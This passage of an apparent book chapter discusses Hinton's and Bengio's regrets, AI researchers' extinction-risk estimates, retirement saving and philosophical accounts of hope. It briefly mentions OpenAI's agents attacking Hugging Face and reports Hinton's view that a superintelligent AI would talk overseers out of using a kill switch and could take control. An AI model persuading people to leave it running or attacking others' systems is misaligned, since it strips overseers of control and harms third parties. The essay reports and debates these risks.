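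## The regret of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Unlike Yudkowsky, who grieved over work that hadn't succeeded, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had spent decades developing methods that worked, and by 2023 both men were afraid of them. They had shared the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun, and reporters called the three the "godfathers" of AI. LeCun thinks the warnings of catastrophe are overblown. Hinton and Bengio made their warnings public in May 2023. Newspapers reported that both regretted their life's work, but each soon said that this wasn't quite right.

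### What Hinton told reporters in May 2023

*The New York Times* announced on 1 May that Hinton had left Google, and wrote that a part of him now regretted his life's work. McNicoll's profile for *The Week*, *Geoffrey Hinton*, includes the accompanying remark, in which Hinton consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. The *Times* quoted the excuse directly but paraphrased the regret. Fortune (2023) soon left out the qualification "a part of him", writing that Hinton "regrets the work he has devoted his life to".

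Within days Hinton gave his own account in an interview, which the blogger paserbyp (2023) reposted. He said the *Times* reporter had "tried very hard to get me to say I had regrets", and that he had eventually said maybe he had slight ones. He thought it had been perfectly reasonable to study artificial neural networks in the 1970s and 1980s, when nobody could foresee the current stage of AI, and until very recently he had believed that any existential threat was a long way off. He concluded that he didn't really have any regrets about what he did. Joshua Rothman, who interviewed him at length for *The New Yorker*, said the same on a radio programme, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*. The best-known case of an AI scientist repenting is therefore mostly a misunderstanding, though it arose from something Hinton had said.

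Lazarus (2023) reported in *The godfather of AI* that Hinton had been unable to sleep for months. Hinton told *MIT Technology Review* that when people guess the chance of a misfortune, optimists say 5%, pessimists say it is bound to happen, and mildly depressed people say about 40% and are usually right. He put himself among the mildly depressed, "which is why I'm scared".

On CNN, Hinton said he had no solution to the problem of controlling machines smarter than people, and that it wasn't clear to him that anyone could solve it. He hadn't signed the open letter asking for a pause because he expected Chinese researchers to carry on if Americans stopped. He thought the American and Chinese governments might agree on preventing an AI takeover, because a takeover would hurt both, and he wanted a big research effort. But he couldn't name anything he expected to work, so in the spring of 2023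 he was nearer to despair than to regret.

Hinton had not exactly given up his job to say this. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reports that he wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and added that the company had acted very responsibly. But in the reposted interview, the first reason he gave was his age: he was 75, his memory was worse, and he forgot things when he programmed. In a December 2025 conversation, published as TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he said he had always planned to retire at 75 and had only timed his departure so that he could speak freely to the *Times* on 1 May.

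One reader of Hinton's 2023 interviews was sad to learn that he planned to spend his time watching Netflix, seeing his children and working on a new learning algorithm. Another replied that many people would have retired ten years earlier. But Hinton kept giving interviews, and by 2025 he described warning people about AI as his mission.

### Two kinds of regret

After Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, a journalist asked him about the *Times* article, Scienceline reports. He distinguished the guilty regret people feel when they have done something they knew they shouldn't do from regret about something they would do again in the same circumstances but that may turn out badly. Hinton said he had the second kind. Physics World quotes his reason, a worry that the overall result might be "systems more intelligent than us that eventually take control".

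Philosophers have a standard example of blameless regret, in which a careful lorry driver hits a child who runs into the road. Nobody blames him, but most people would find it odd if he felt no worse than a passer-by, because he was the one driving. Hinton's regret, as he later described it, is milder than the driver's, because a passer-by could share it. In the December 2025 conversation, Jany Hejuan Zhao, the founder of NextFin.AI, asked whether he regretted helping to push humanity into a dangerous situation. TMTPost's *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (2025) reports his answer that AI was coming faster than people had expected, that there might not be time to work out how to live with it, and that "in that sense, I regret a bit that".

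Hinton's distinction also leaves out negligence, which falls between guilt and bad luck. Anyone who acted on their beliefs at the time can say they would do the same again with the same knowledge, even if those beliefs were careless, like those of a driver who didn't know his brakes were bad because he never had them checked. Hinton has come close to admitting a little negligence. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded for NobelPrize.org in December 2024, he was asked what he could have done differently. He said he wished he had been concerned about the existential threat sooner, and pointed out that the mathematician Alan Turing had implied in the early 1950s that people would be finished once machines became smarter than them. That weekend he said again that he would do the same research, but added "I wish I'd thought about safety earlier", as CKPG Today's *Nobel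 recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reported. In May 2023 he had called the present stage unforeseeable, yet by his own later account Turing had seen the problem before Hinton's career began.

In the 1980s Hinton's group trained a language model on 112 examples, and it would have been odd to stop for fear of where that might lead. By 2013, when Google bought his company for $44 million and he went to work there, the technology was far more powerful and had a rich company behind it. He told the *Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. Thirty years is about the length of a student's career, so even on his own forecast somebody in his position had reason to start thinking about the consequences.

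### Sadness, risk and maternal instincts

In January 2026 Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that he was "very sad". According to a summary of the interview on Stellar Moments, he also said he would not undo his part in developing AI, since others would have developed it without him. He had told Zhao that when he helped to develop AI he expected it to be mainly good, raising productivity and improving health care and education. A year before the *Newsnight* interview, he discussed how his experience of grief shapes his thinking about the future of AI in *Denial Isn't the Answer w/ Geoffrey Hinton* (2025), an episode of the podcast *TechStuff*.

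Hinton's sadness doesn't come from a belief that humanity is finished. Fortune reported in January 2026 that he puts the chance of AI wiping out humans after the development of superintelligence at 10% to 20%. The overall chance is nearly the same, because he expects superintelligence to come eventually unless people blow themselves up first. At the end of 2024, he guessed there was a 50% chance that AI smarter than people would arrive in four to 19 years.

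Hinton doesn't hold these numbers firmly. When CBS asked him in March 2023 for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he said it was "somewhere between 1% and 100%". He compares forecasting AI to driving in fog. If 100 yards of fog block 99% of the light from the car ahead, 200 yards block 99.99%, so tail lights that are clear at one distance are invisible at twice that distance. He thinks people can see the next year or two of AI fairly well, but that ten years is much too far. He calls people crazy if they are sure either that AI will take over or that everything will be fine, so he disagrees with both Yudkowsky's near-certainty and the optimists.

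Hinton told Zhao that for a while he couldn't see a good scenario, although his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction leaves at least an 80% chance that humanity survives. A person can expect humanity to survive and still not see a good future. Hinton's worst case begins with mass unemployment in the West that encourages fascism, and ends with people extinct or irrelevant. Someone may also believe that things will probably turn out tolerably without being able to say how, much as a patient can trust the survival figures for an illness before anyone has chosen a treatment. Hinton's gloom was easy to exaggerate, as in the title of a June 2025 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), "I Tried to Warn Them, But We've Already Lost Control!"

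In August 2025, Hinton suggested that developers give AI something like maternal instincts (Shein, 2025, *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity*). He argues that less intelligent things hardly ever control more intelligent ones, and the only example he knows is a baby controlling its mother. Mothers evolved to respond this way: a mother can't bear the sound of crying, her hormones reward her for being kind, and she genuinely cares about the baby. He wants developers to build an AI that cares about people more than about itself, with humanity as the baby. The AI could rewrite its own code to stop caring, but he thinks it wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their feelings for a child. If one AI did go bad, he would rely on other maternal AIs to restrain it.

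Hinton would rather give AI maternal instincts than rely on the usual safeguards. He argues that a kill switch would fail because a much cleverer AI would persuade whoever was in charge of the switch not to use it. He is also impatient with talk of alignment, because people's values conflict, and he compares aligning AI with human values to drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles to each other. But his own proposal is a form of alignment, since it means giving a system a particular goal that it will keep. Nobody knows how to do this reliably, whether the goal is obedience or love, and even countless generations of evolution have not made maternal care reliable, since some mothers still neglect their children.

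Hinton would like several countries to set up research institutes, each with access to its own country's most capable AI. The institutes would test ways of stopping a system from wanting control and share the ones that worked, without revealing what makes their best systems clever. He expects governments to cooperate on this because none of them wants AI to take over, though he doesn't expect the United States to take part while Donald Trump is in power.

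Hinton had already used the example of a mother and baby in his December 2024 Nobel interview, but as a reason to worry. He used it to show how rarely a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and how much work evolution had to do to produce a single case. Eight months later he presented the same case as something to copy. He told Zhao that people had to change how they framed the problem, and his own hope seems to have returned because he had done so and thought of something worth trying. The risk estimate attached to his name stayed at 10% to 20%, so the proposal is good evidence of his state of mind but very little evidence that the danger has receded.

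### What Bengio meant by "lost"

In August 2023 Bengio rejected the BBC's 31 May headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. But Saudi Gazette's reprint of the article, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work* (2023), quotes him as saying "You could say I feel lost", so his denial needs explanation.

The quoted words don't mention Bengio's life's work. The BBC made that connection in its summary, writing that his work had given him direction and a sense of identity and was no longer clear to him. Fortune (2023) wrote instead that he felt lost because of the direction in which AI was heading. People often say "you could say" when they accept a word someone else has suggested. Most likely Bengio agreed that "lost" described his state of mind that spring, and objected when a headline applied it to nearly four decades of research.

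By his own account, Bengio was changing his mind about whether his current research was good for humanity. He had spent more than two years on a new way to train large neural networks, which he hoped would give AI systems the deliberate reasoning they lacked. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, probably because of more computing power and better or longer training rather than a fundamental change in design. AI systems had gained some of the reasoning they lacked without his method, and his method might supply the rest. He realised that researchers, "myself included until now", were racing to build systems that nobody knew how to control.

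The BBC reported that Bengio would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had known how fast AI would develop. Hinton has said almost the same thing, so both men chiefly regret not thinking about safety sooner.

Bengio has less excuse than Hinton for overlooking the dangers of AI, and he knows it. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that AI systems could become dangerous if their behaviour departed from what people intended. Bengio writes that he understood the argument intellectually but hadn't taken in what it meant for his own career, and carried on, "somehow looking the other way". He still thought human-level AI was far off, and he accepted a common argument that it would probably work so differently from existing systems that nobody could design safeguards for it yet. He was concerned about the effects of his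 field, and worked on the Montreal Declaration for responsible AI in 2017 and 2018 before leading an international working group on the subject. But he thought regulation against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons would be enough.

Bengio's regret isn't guilty regret by Hinton's definition, because Bengio didn't believe at the time that he was doing wrong. But Russell had explained the danger to him about four years before he acted on it, so this is a clear case of negligence, which Hinton's two kinds of regret leave out.

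### Why researchers look away

In his essay, Bengio tries to explain why able researchers with similar values disagree so sharply about the danger. He thinks that people need to see themselves as good and their work as useful, and that this belief gives them the energy to carry on. Someone whose identity rests on helping humanity will find it painful to consider that they may have contributed to something destructive, and will be tempted to push the thought away or settle for a reassuring argument. He includes himself in this, and he asks people with strong positions on either side to examine the feelings behind their certainty. He thinks it is as unscientific to be certain of doom as to ridicule the danger as science fiction.

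Bengio uses a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard to show that a modest probability can still justify caution. Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction, and that the conservative thing was to play down the possibility. Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume it would happen and take every necessary precaution. Bengio wants scientists to follow Fermi when they make claims and Szilard when they decide what to do. Fermi's 10% is the bottom of Hinton's range for AI, so on this reasoning Hinton's estimate would justify strong precautions even though he thinks extinction is unlikely.

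Bengio acted on his fears more practically than Hinton did. He signed the open letter that Hinton declined to sign. He told the BBC that governments should track and audit every company building powerful AI, as they do with makers of aircraft and medicines, and that people working closely with such systems should have ethical training and some kind of certificate. He testified before the US Senate that summer, and after the essay on psychology he published a proposal for a network of laboratories in several countries that would do AI research for the public good. Hinton told CNN that he was no expert on regulation, "just a scientist who suddenly realized" that these systems were becoming smarter than people. Their circumstances probably explain some of the difference, because Hinton was retiring while Bengio had an ongoing research programme he could redirect.

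Bengio never publicly gave up hope in 2023. "It's never too late to improve," he told the BBC. Comparing AI with climate change, he said it would have been better not to put so much carbon into the atmosphere, "but let's see what we can do now". Hinton said the same year that he had no solution and doubted whether one existed.

### Whether somebody else would have done it

Bengio's warning about reassuring arguments applies to the one Hinton gave the *Times*, which Hinton himself called "the normal excuse" and said he used to console himself. In December 2025 he told Zhao that science would have been much slower without Newton or Einstein, but that without him "things might have been delayed a week or two". On *Newsnight* a month later, he put the delay at "a week or so".

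His best evidence is the history of backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks. Suppose someone wants a network to recognise birds. They start with random connection strengths, show it a picture of a bird, and get a useless answer, such as a score of 0.5 for "bird". Backpropagation works backwards from the answer through the layers and finds, for every connection, which small change would help raise the score to 0.501. After many such corrections on many pictures, the network can tell birds from other things. People often credit Hinton with the algorithm, but in 2023 he said that many different groups had discovered it. His own group's contribution was to show, using the language model trained on 112 examples, that it could make a network form useful internal representations. If several groups discovered the algorithm separately, the absence of any one of them would have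 made little difference to its discovery.

Other remarks by Hinton suggest that he would have been hard to replace. He told Zhao that 20 or 40 years ago perhaps a hundred people in the world were working on neural networks, compared with hundreds of thousands now. A field that small has few people ready to take over from somebody who leaves. In his Nobel interview, he recalled that almost everybody in computer science thought neural networks were nonsense, and that journals basically refused to publish work on them. Hinton said he was helped to persist by having been an unbeliever at a Christian school, where everyone around him believed something he thought was obviously false, and that temperament is presumably rare.

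By Hinton's account, about ten years passed between his tiny language model and Bengio's demonstration that the same network worked on natural language. That is a long delay if other researchers were only a week or two behind Hinton, though slow computers were probably part of the reason. Hinton also taught Ilya Sutskever, who became one of the most influential scientists at OpenAI. The host of Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) said that AI as we know it might not exist without Hinton. This is probably too strong, since faster computers would sooner or later have led somebody to try neural networks again. But that would probably have taken much longer than a week or two, though there is no way to test this.

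Even if he is right about the figure, it doesn't excuse much. Suppose that losing any one of the hundred researchers would have delayed AI by only a week or two. If those delays add up, the hundred together brought AI forward by 100 to 200 weeks, or about two to four years. The real total would be greater, because if all of them had left, nobody would have remained to catch up. A soldier in a firing squad can also say that the prisoner would have died without his shot, and most people don't think this clears him. If anything clears Hinton, it is that in the 1980s he had no idea his work could endanger anyone.

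A week or two isn't obviously a small matter either, if the stakes are what Hinton believes they are. He is sorry that there may not be enough time to prepare, so time is the right thing to measure. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each extra year of preparation lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Losing two weeks would then raise it by about 0.04 points, or an expected three million deaths among the eight billion people alive. But the same two weeks would also bring forward any medical benefits of AI, and more than two million people die in an ordinary fortnight, so the speedup might do more good than harm. The week or two that Hinton offers as a reason not to feel guilty could therefore mean millions of lives lost or saved.

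The excuse would also cover too many people. Anyone building advanced AI today can say that somebody else would do it, and with hundreds of thousands of researchers in the field, they have better evidence than Hinton did. Researchers who stay at AI companies because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead make a stronger claim, that their replacements would do the job worse. Hinton doesn't accept the excuse from everyone. He told Zhao that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were "just irresponsible", though by his own reasoning AI would arrive at about the same time without them. He was kinder to the other company leaders, who he thinks know the risks and would like to reduce them but are in a very difficult situation. He appears to judge them all by what they know and what they do about it. By that standard, his ignorance is a good defence of his early work, and he doesn't need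 to claim that he was replaceable.

### Regret and fame

Before 2023 Hinton was famous mainly among computer scientists, but he is now widely known to the public. University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows, ‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton heads to* (2024) reported, two months after he won the Nobel Prize, that strangers regularly asked him for selfies and that a flight attendant had announced his presence over the intercom. The podcast host who doubted that AI would exist without him also thought he might be even more famous for his warnings than for his research. This invites the suspicion that von Neumann voiced about the atomic scientists, that a person who confesses guilt is also claiming credit. A scientist who regrets modern AI gets headlines that he would not get for regretting an obscure paper, and he reminds everybody that he helped to create AI.

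The suspicion fits Hinton badly, because he keeps turning down credit as well as blame. He told Zhao that the press loves to attribute a discovery to one person and that in science this is nearly always nonsense. He also tried to share his Nobel money with Terry Sejnowski. In the 1980s they had developed the Boltzmann machine, one of the ideas that won Hinton the prize, and had agreed to split the money if only one of them ever won for it. Sejnowski declined his part, so Hinton used it to set up an award in Sejnowski's name for young researchers with "crazy theories of how the brain works". Bengio probably didn't want to be known for his anguish either, since he opened an essay by correcting the BBC's headline about it.

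Hinton sought publicity when he timed his retirement for the *Times*, but anyone who believes the public is in danger has to get its attention somehow. His motives don't affect whether the danger exists.

Listeners tend to believe a statement more readily when the speaker has something to lose by making it. Hinton had fairly little to lose by speaking out, since he was retiring at 75 and had already won the highest prize in his field. Bengio probably had more to lose, because he was casting doubt on work he was still doing. Listeners could reasonably give his change of mind a little extra weight for that reason, though neither man's feelings can replace an argument that AI is dangerous. Researchers who aren't worried deserve the same scrutiny. LeCun's reputation rests on the same technology, and if Bengio is right about how people protect their self-image, LeCun has a motive to see the danger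 as small.

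## High risk estimates without hopelessness

Matteo Wong opened *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* by reporting that Nate Soares doesn't save for retirement. "I just don't expect the world to be around," Soares told him in the summer of 2025. A few weeks earlier, Wong had heard something similar from Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Hendrycks expected that by the time he could draw on a pension, he would live in a world in which "everything is fully automated", "if we're around", he added.

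Soares and Hendrycks gave different reasons for not saving for retirement. Soares thinks there will probably be nobody left to retire. Hendrycks mainly described a world in which machines do all the work, and mentioned extinction as a possibility. Tangermann retold the story for the website Futurism in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* and wrote that Hendrycks, too, expected humanity to be gone by the time he would retire.

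A researcher's decision to stop saving for retirement doesn't by itself show whether they expect AI to go well or badly, because some optimists about AI also see no point in saving. Elon Musk expects AI, robotics and energy to bring such abundance that people won't need retirement savings, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* reports an objection from Olivia Mitchell, who works on pensions at the Wharton business school, that AI could make the world richer without everyone getting a share.

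### Why Soares stopped saving

Soares returned to the subject in October 2026 on a podcast hosted by Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*. Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that he put the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at more than 50%. He said he wasn't saving for retirement and hadn't paid into his Google 401(k) for a decade. Soares left Google in 2014, and Americans generally can't pay into a former employer's 401(k), so the fact that he isn't saving elsewhere matters more.

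His decision could be a sign of despair, a consistent response to his forecast, or a way of getting people to believe him. A simple model from economics helps with consistency. Suppose a person divides their income between the present and an equally long old age, which they will reach with probability p. If extra money matters less the more of it they have, in the way economists usually represent with a logarithm, they do best by choosing present spending c₁ and later spending c₂ to maximise

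ln c₁ + p ln c₂.

The answer is to save a share p / (1 + p) of income, where p is the chance of reaching old age. Somebody certain to reach old age saves half, which is unrealistically high because the two periods are equally long, but the comparison between people is still useful. Compared with that person, somebody with a 50% chance should save two thirds as much, or a third of income, and somebody with a 10% chance should save a little under a fifth as much.

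A 50% risk of extinction therefore doesn't justify saving nothing. But Soares put the risk above 50%, and his estimate covered only the next ten years. If the risk stayed at 50% in each of three decades before he retired, he would have a 12.5% chance of reaching retirement, and he should save about 22% as much as someone sure of reaching old age. He might also doubt that money would be worth much if people survived a transition to superintelligence. His decision not to save is a little more extreme than his forecast requires, but roughly consistent with it.

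Soares's decision to stop saving for retirement makes his warnings somewhat more believable. Audiences often suspect that people who predict extinction don't mean it, and a person who stops saving will be poorer if the prediction is wrong. This is evidence that Soares is sincere, though not that he is right. He probably didn't do it for an audience, since he stopped saving years before ChatGPT made reporters interested in his opinions. But talking about the decision can mislead people. In the headline of *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*, Wilkins (2026) attributed it to Soares being "So Sure We're All Going to Die". Yet Soares had told Thompson that he was doing everything he could to prevent extinction and added, "I don't think it's inevitable."

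Soares is very confident about how things would end if somebody built a superintelligence with today's methods. He compared this to playing chess against the champion Magnus Carlsen, saying that he was sure of the result but less sure which piece would deliver checkmate. His overall risk estimate of more than 50% also has to allow for the chance that nobody builds one within ten years. If, for illustration, he puts the chance of extinction at 95% once somebody builds one, and ignores other dangers, an overall risk of 50% implies about a 53% chance that somebody builds one in that time. Nearly all his hope must then lie in the 47% chance that nobody does.

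This explains why he can dismiss the industry's safety measures and keep campaigning for a halt, which he still thinks is possible. He told Wong that it was silly to talk about seat belts while driving towards a cliff. According to Mint, he wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI and steer research towards narrower uses, such as treating cancer. When Thompson asked what he would do with unlimited money, Soares said he would buy the chip supply chain and stop selling chips to AI companies.

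### Committed people in a bad year

In interviews for *MIT Technology Review*, Garrison Lovely found similar persistence among 20 people who work on AI safety. They remained committed although the previous six months had put them on the defensive, as Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* recounts. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed people in August 2025, and talk of an AI bubble had displaced much of the discussion of danger. Before these setbacks, they had helped shape the Biden administration's AI policy and organised calls for international "red lines".

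But slower progress ought to be good news for anyone who fears superintelligence, even if it makes them look foolish. "AI 2027" describes a scenario in which AI wipes out humanity around 2030, and two people who worked on it told Wong that August that they had already pushed back their forecast for superintelligent AI. Lovely's interviews are therefore good evidence that these people could stand being doubted, but weaker evidence of how people cope when they think disaster is close and nobody can stop it. Lovely's interviewees were also still working on the problem, and anyone who had given up would have been harder to find.

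### What philosophers mean by hope

Philosophers usually start from an account of hope set out in the 1960s by R. S. Downie and J. P. Day, among others. On this account, a person hopes for an outcome if they want it and believe it is possible but not certain. It requires no minimum probability, so someone who puts the risk of extinction at 99.99% and wants humanity to survive can still hope that it will.

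On this account, a high risk estimate doesn't entail despair, but the standard for hope may be too low. Almost anyone who wants something and hasn't ruled it out counts as hopeful, including Yudkowsky in April 2022 and people who have stopped thinking about the matter.

Adrienne Martin, in *How We Hope* (2013), illustrates a gap in the standard account of hope with two cancer patients who enter an early drug trial. Both want to be cured and know that the chance is below 1%. One is taking part mainly to help future patients, while the tiny chance of a cure keeps the other going. The standard account treats them alike, though most people would say that the second has much more hope. Martin argues that this is because the second patient treats the chance as good enough to act on and to build plans and daydreams around. Whether it is good enough depends on the odds, but also on what else matters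 to the patient and what hoping does for her.

Ariel Meirav's 2009 explanation is that hope depends on how people see whoever or whatever will decide the outcome. If two people agree on the odds, the one who sees the deciding power as good will hope and the one who doesn't will despair. Someone waiting for a verdict, for example, may hope because they trust the judge. This fits AI safety researchers rather well, because most of them have little control over what companies and governments do. In 2022 Yudkowsky expected Facebook to destroy the world if DeepMind and Anthropic held back. A year later his hope rose slightly when he learned how ordinary people reacted to the danger, though his estimate of the technical problem hadn't changed. Soares told Thompson that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had given him hope, because it showed part of his argument to the public without,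 as far as anyone knew, doing lasting harm.

People also despair about their own contribution. The political philosopher Catriona McKinnon has examined this kind of despair about climate change, where a person may feel that cutting their own emissions is useless. She argues that the judgements behind it are unsound. An AI safety researcher can similarly believe that humanity may well survive and still think that their own work makes no difference to whether it does.

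### What psychologists ask

The standard clinical measure of hopelessness is the Beck Hopelessness Scale of 1974. Patients mark 20 statements true or false. The statements cover their feelings about the future, their expectations, and whether they still see any point in trying. The answers add up to a score from 0 to 20, and clinicians use high scores as a warning sign of suicide risk.

The scale's statements concern the patient's own life rather than humanity, and one is about being unable to imagine that life ten years ahead. Soares could reasonably mark it as true because of his forecast, even when he is in good spirits. His score would therefore combine a belief about AI with the state of mind the scale is meant to detect. The statements about giving up would separate the two better, since a person who campaigns for a treaty presumably sees some point in trying.

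Another psychologist, C. R. Snyder, published a scale in 1991 that directly measures hope. It rates how able people feel to pursue their goals and how easily they can think of ways to reach them. Soares would probably score well on the second part because he has a list of things he wants governments to do. Yudkowsky probably would not have scored well on it in 2022, when he could not say how he would redirect other researchers.

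### Two people who both say 90%

Suppose that Ruth and Owen both work on AI safety and both put the chance of catastrophe at 90%.

Ruth thinks the risk is 90% if people like her keep working and 94% if they don't. If the field's roughly 1,100 full-time staff share those four percentage points equally, each of them lowers the risk by about 0.0036 points, which amounts to an expected 290,000 lives saved among the eight billion people alive. Owen thinks the risk would be 90% whether or not anybody worked on it, because two governments will decide the matter and neither is listening.

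Ruth is miserable. She sleeps badly, checks the news too often and avoids talking about the future with her sister's children. She pays into a pension because stopping would upset her husband. Owen was miserable for a year and then felt better. He left the field, took up gardening, and cancelled his pension to spend the money on travel. He tells friends truthfully that he has rarely been happier.

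Owen seems closer to despair than Ruth, though most people would guess the reverse. He has stopped believing that anything he or his colleagues could do would help, and she hasn't. On the standard account both of them hope, since both want the 10% to come true. On Martin's account Ruth hopes much more, because she treats the 10% as a reason to work. Owen may still hope a little if he trusts the two governments more than he admits.

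If a reporter asked only for a risk estimate, researchers who have lost hope and those who haven't would sound identical, and asking about their pensions would obscure the difference further. A reporter would learn more by asking what each researcher thinks would change the estimate.

### Estimates and savings compared

In November 2026 Business Insider asked six AI safety experts what their risk estimates were and whether their fears had changed how they saved money. Several outlets relayed the answers, including Mint in *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement* and, in more detail, the Greek newspaper Ημέρα in *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη* (2026).

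| Researcher | Risk estimate | Work on the problem | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% within a century, unless humanity changes course | Argues that nobody can control superintelligence | Pays in as much as he can |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% in his lifetime | Founded a policy nonprofit, Balsa Research | Much as he would anyway |
| David Krueger | Over 50%, perhaps within five years | Runs the nonprofit Evitable | Spends no time planning for retirement |
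| Nate Soares | Over 50% within ten years | Campaigns for a halt | None |
| Adam Gleave | 15% over several decades | Runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch | No figure for extinction, which he thinks possible | Wants stronger laws and monitoring | Unchanged |

The six don't represent the field, as Mint points out, and some of their estimates include catastrophes short of extinction. But how much they save doesn't follow the order of their estimates. The most pessimistic saves as much as he can, while Soares, the only one who says he has stopped saving, gave an estimate in the middle of the group.

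Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reasons that if humanity does survive, he would rather not be poor. On the simple model above, someone with a 0.1% chance of reaching old age should save almost nothing, but Yampolskiy's estimate covers a century, while Soares's covers a decade. A 50% chance of surviving each decade leaves about one chance in a thousand of surviving ten decades, which is a 99.9% risk. If the danger were spread evenly, the two men would be making the same forecast. The risk may not be that even, but a person with Yampolskiy's estimate could still have a fair chance of reaching retirement.

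His estimate is also conditional, which makes despair a less likely reading of it than of the bare 99.99% that Axios reported. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he compared keeping a superintelligence safe indefinitely to building a perpetual motion machine, and said he was publishing further proofs to convince people who still doubted that it was impossible. On the standard account, he can't hope for a technical solution because he doesn't think one is possible, but he can still hope that people won't build a superintelligence. If he had given up on that, he would have less reason to keep trying to persuade them.

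Krueger has made larger personal sacrifices than Soares. He has turned down highly paid industry jobs and chosen not to have children. He fears humanity could lose control of advanced AI in 2026 or 2027, and says he has devoted his life to reducing the danger. This suggests he thinks his work could matter, though a person might do the same out of duty.

Gleave worries that superintelligent AI would take most people's jobs, including his, so he wants more money in reserve. About half his investments are in broad global share indices. He also holds shares in companies that supply AI developers with data centres and memory chips. If AI turns out to matter less than he expects, he reasons, he will lose money but have many working years left to earn it back. Yampolskiy avoids investing directly in the laboratories building advanced AI. Mowshowitz has invested according to his views on AI and says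 it has paid off.

After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in 2026, Evan Hubinger publicly gave an estimate of over 10% within ten years, which is lower than most of these figures. He still leads alignment science at the company. Listeners can't infer from his estimate whether he is frightened, or how much he thinks his own research lowers the risk. Neither he nor Yampolskiy has said anything to suggest despair, so Hubinger is probably no more in despair than Yampolskiy is. This inference does not depend on 10% being a small number.

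*If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), a column in The Irish Times, told readers that the odds of humans still existing in 2030 were almost 90%, so they should make the most of it. That is sensible advice for personal decisions such as saving for a pension, but a weaker reason to relax, because a 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths.

Few of these researchers have said much about their mood. Mowshowitz says planning gives him and his family peace of mind. Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind, says he is optimistic provided people listen to the pessimists. Wong described the past few years as terrifying for Soares and Hendrycks, but these were Wong's words. People who hear a high risk estimate tend to imagine that whoever gave it is desperate, but for most of these six there is very little evidence either way.

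### Whether very high estimates make hope irrational

Someone could accept all this and still think hope becomes irrational at some point. If a friend with large debts hopes to win the lottery, you object only if they stop looking for work. Perhaps a person who thinks extinction is 99.99% likely and devotes their life to preventing it is making the same mistake.

The comparison is partly right, because the value of work depends on the odds. In Yudkowsky's terms, one bit of dignity doubles the odds of survival. At a 90% risk, that raises the chance of survival from 10% to about 18%. At a 99.99% risk, it raises the chance from 0.01% to 0.02%, a gain roughly 800 times smaller. The estimate therefore affects how much of a life it makes sense to spend on the problem, and people who say that only attitude counts are wrong about this. Still, raising the chance that eight billion people survive by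 0.01 percentage points saves 800,000 lives in expectation, which is far more than anyone's lottery ticket is worth to other people. The debtor is also ignoring a better option, and a person who expects extinction may not have one.

Very high estimates are also less reliable than they look. Suppose you have an argument that extinction is 99.99% likely, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is badly wrong, in which case the risk is 20%. Your overall estimate should then be about 99.2%. The chance of survival rises from 0.01% to about 0.8%, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that you are mistaken. In a field where informed people disagree as much as Yampolskiy and LeCun do, 1% is a modest allowance for error. Anyone who despairs because their estimate is 99.99% rather than 99% is probably too confident in their own reasoning.

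Some kinds of hope do damage people's judgement. The philosopher Philip Pettit describes a substantial form of hope in which people act as though an outcome were more likely than they believe, so that low odds don't demoralise them. This can help someone get through an illness. In AI safety it is close to what Yudkowsky warned against, because a researcher who acts as though a weak plan will work may neglect better ones. Martin's kind of hope doesn't require this, since her patient hopes while knowing that the chance is below 1%.

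Hope can also lead people to give up a lot. A dying patient who pursues one trial after another may lose weeks they could have spent at home. If Krueger's forecast is right, he may have gone without children for very little, and if it is wrong, he may regret that choice more. Whether such a sacrifice is reasonable depends on what else he wanted from life, and he can judge that better than someone who knows only his estimate.

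Soares gave his own answer by adapting C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay about living under the threat of the atomic bomb. Lewis wanted the bomb to find people doing ordinary human things, such as playing tennis, and not cowering. "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties," Soares told Thompson. Lewis's advice suits people who have no say in whether the bomb falls, but Soares thinks he has a little.

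## Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in 2026

Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic on 8 September 2026. That evening he posted seven messages on X, mostly about what other people in the industry believed and why they kept building AI anyway. He gave no risk estimate at the time. The blogger paddo (2026) reported in *I Agree With Jacob* that the first post had 169 million views by 13 September.

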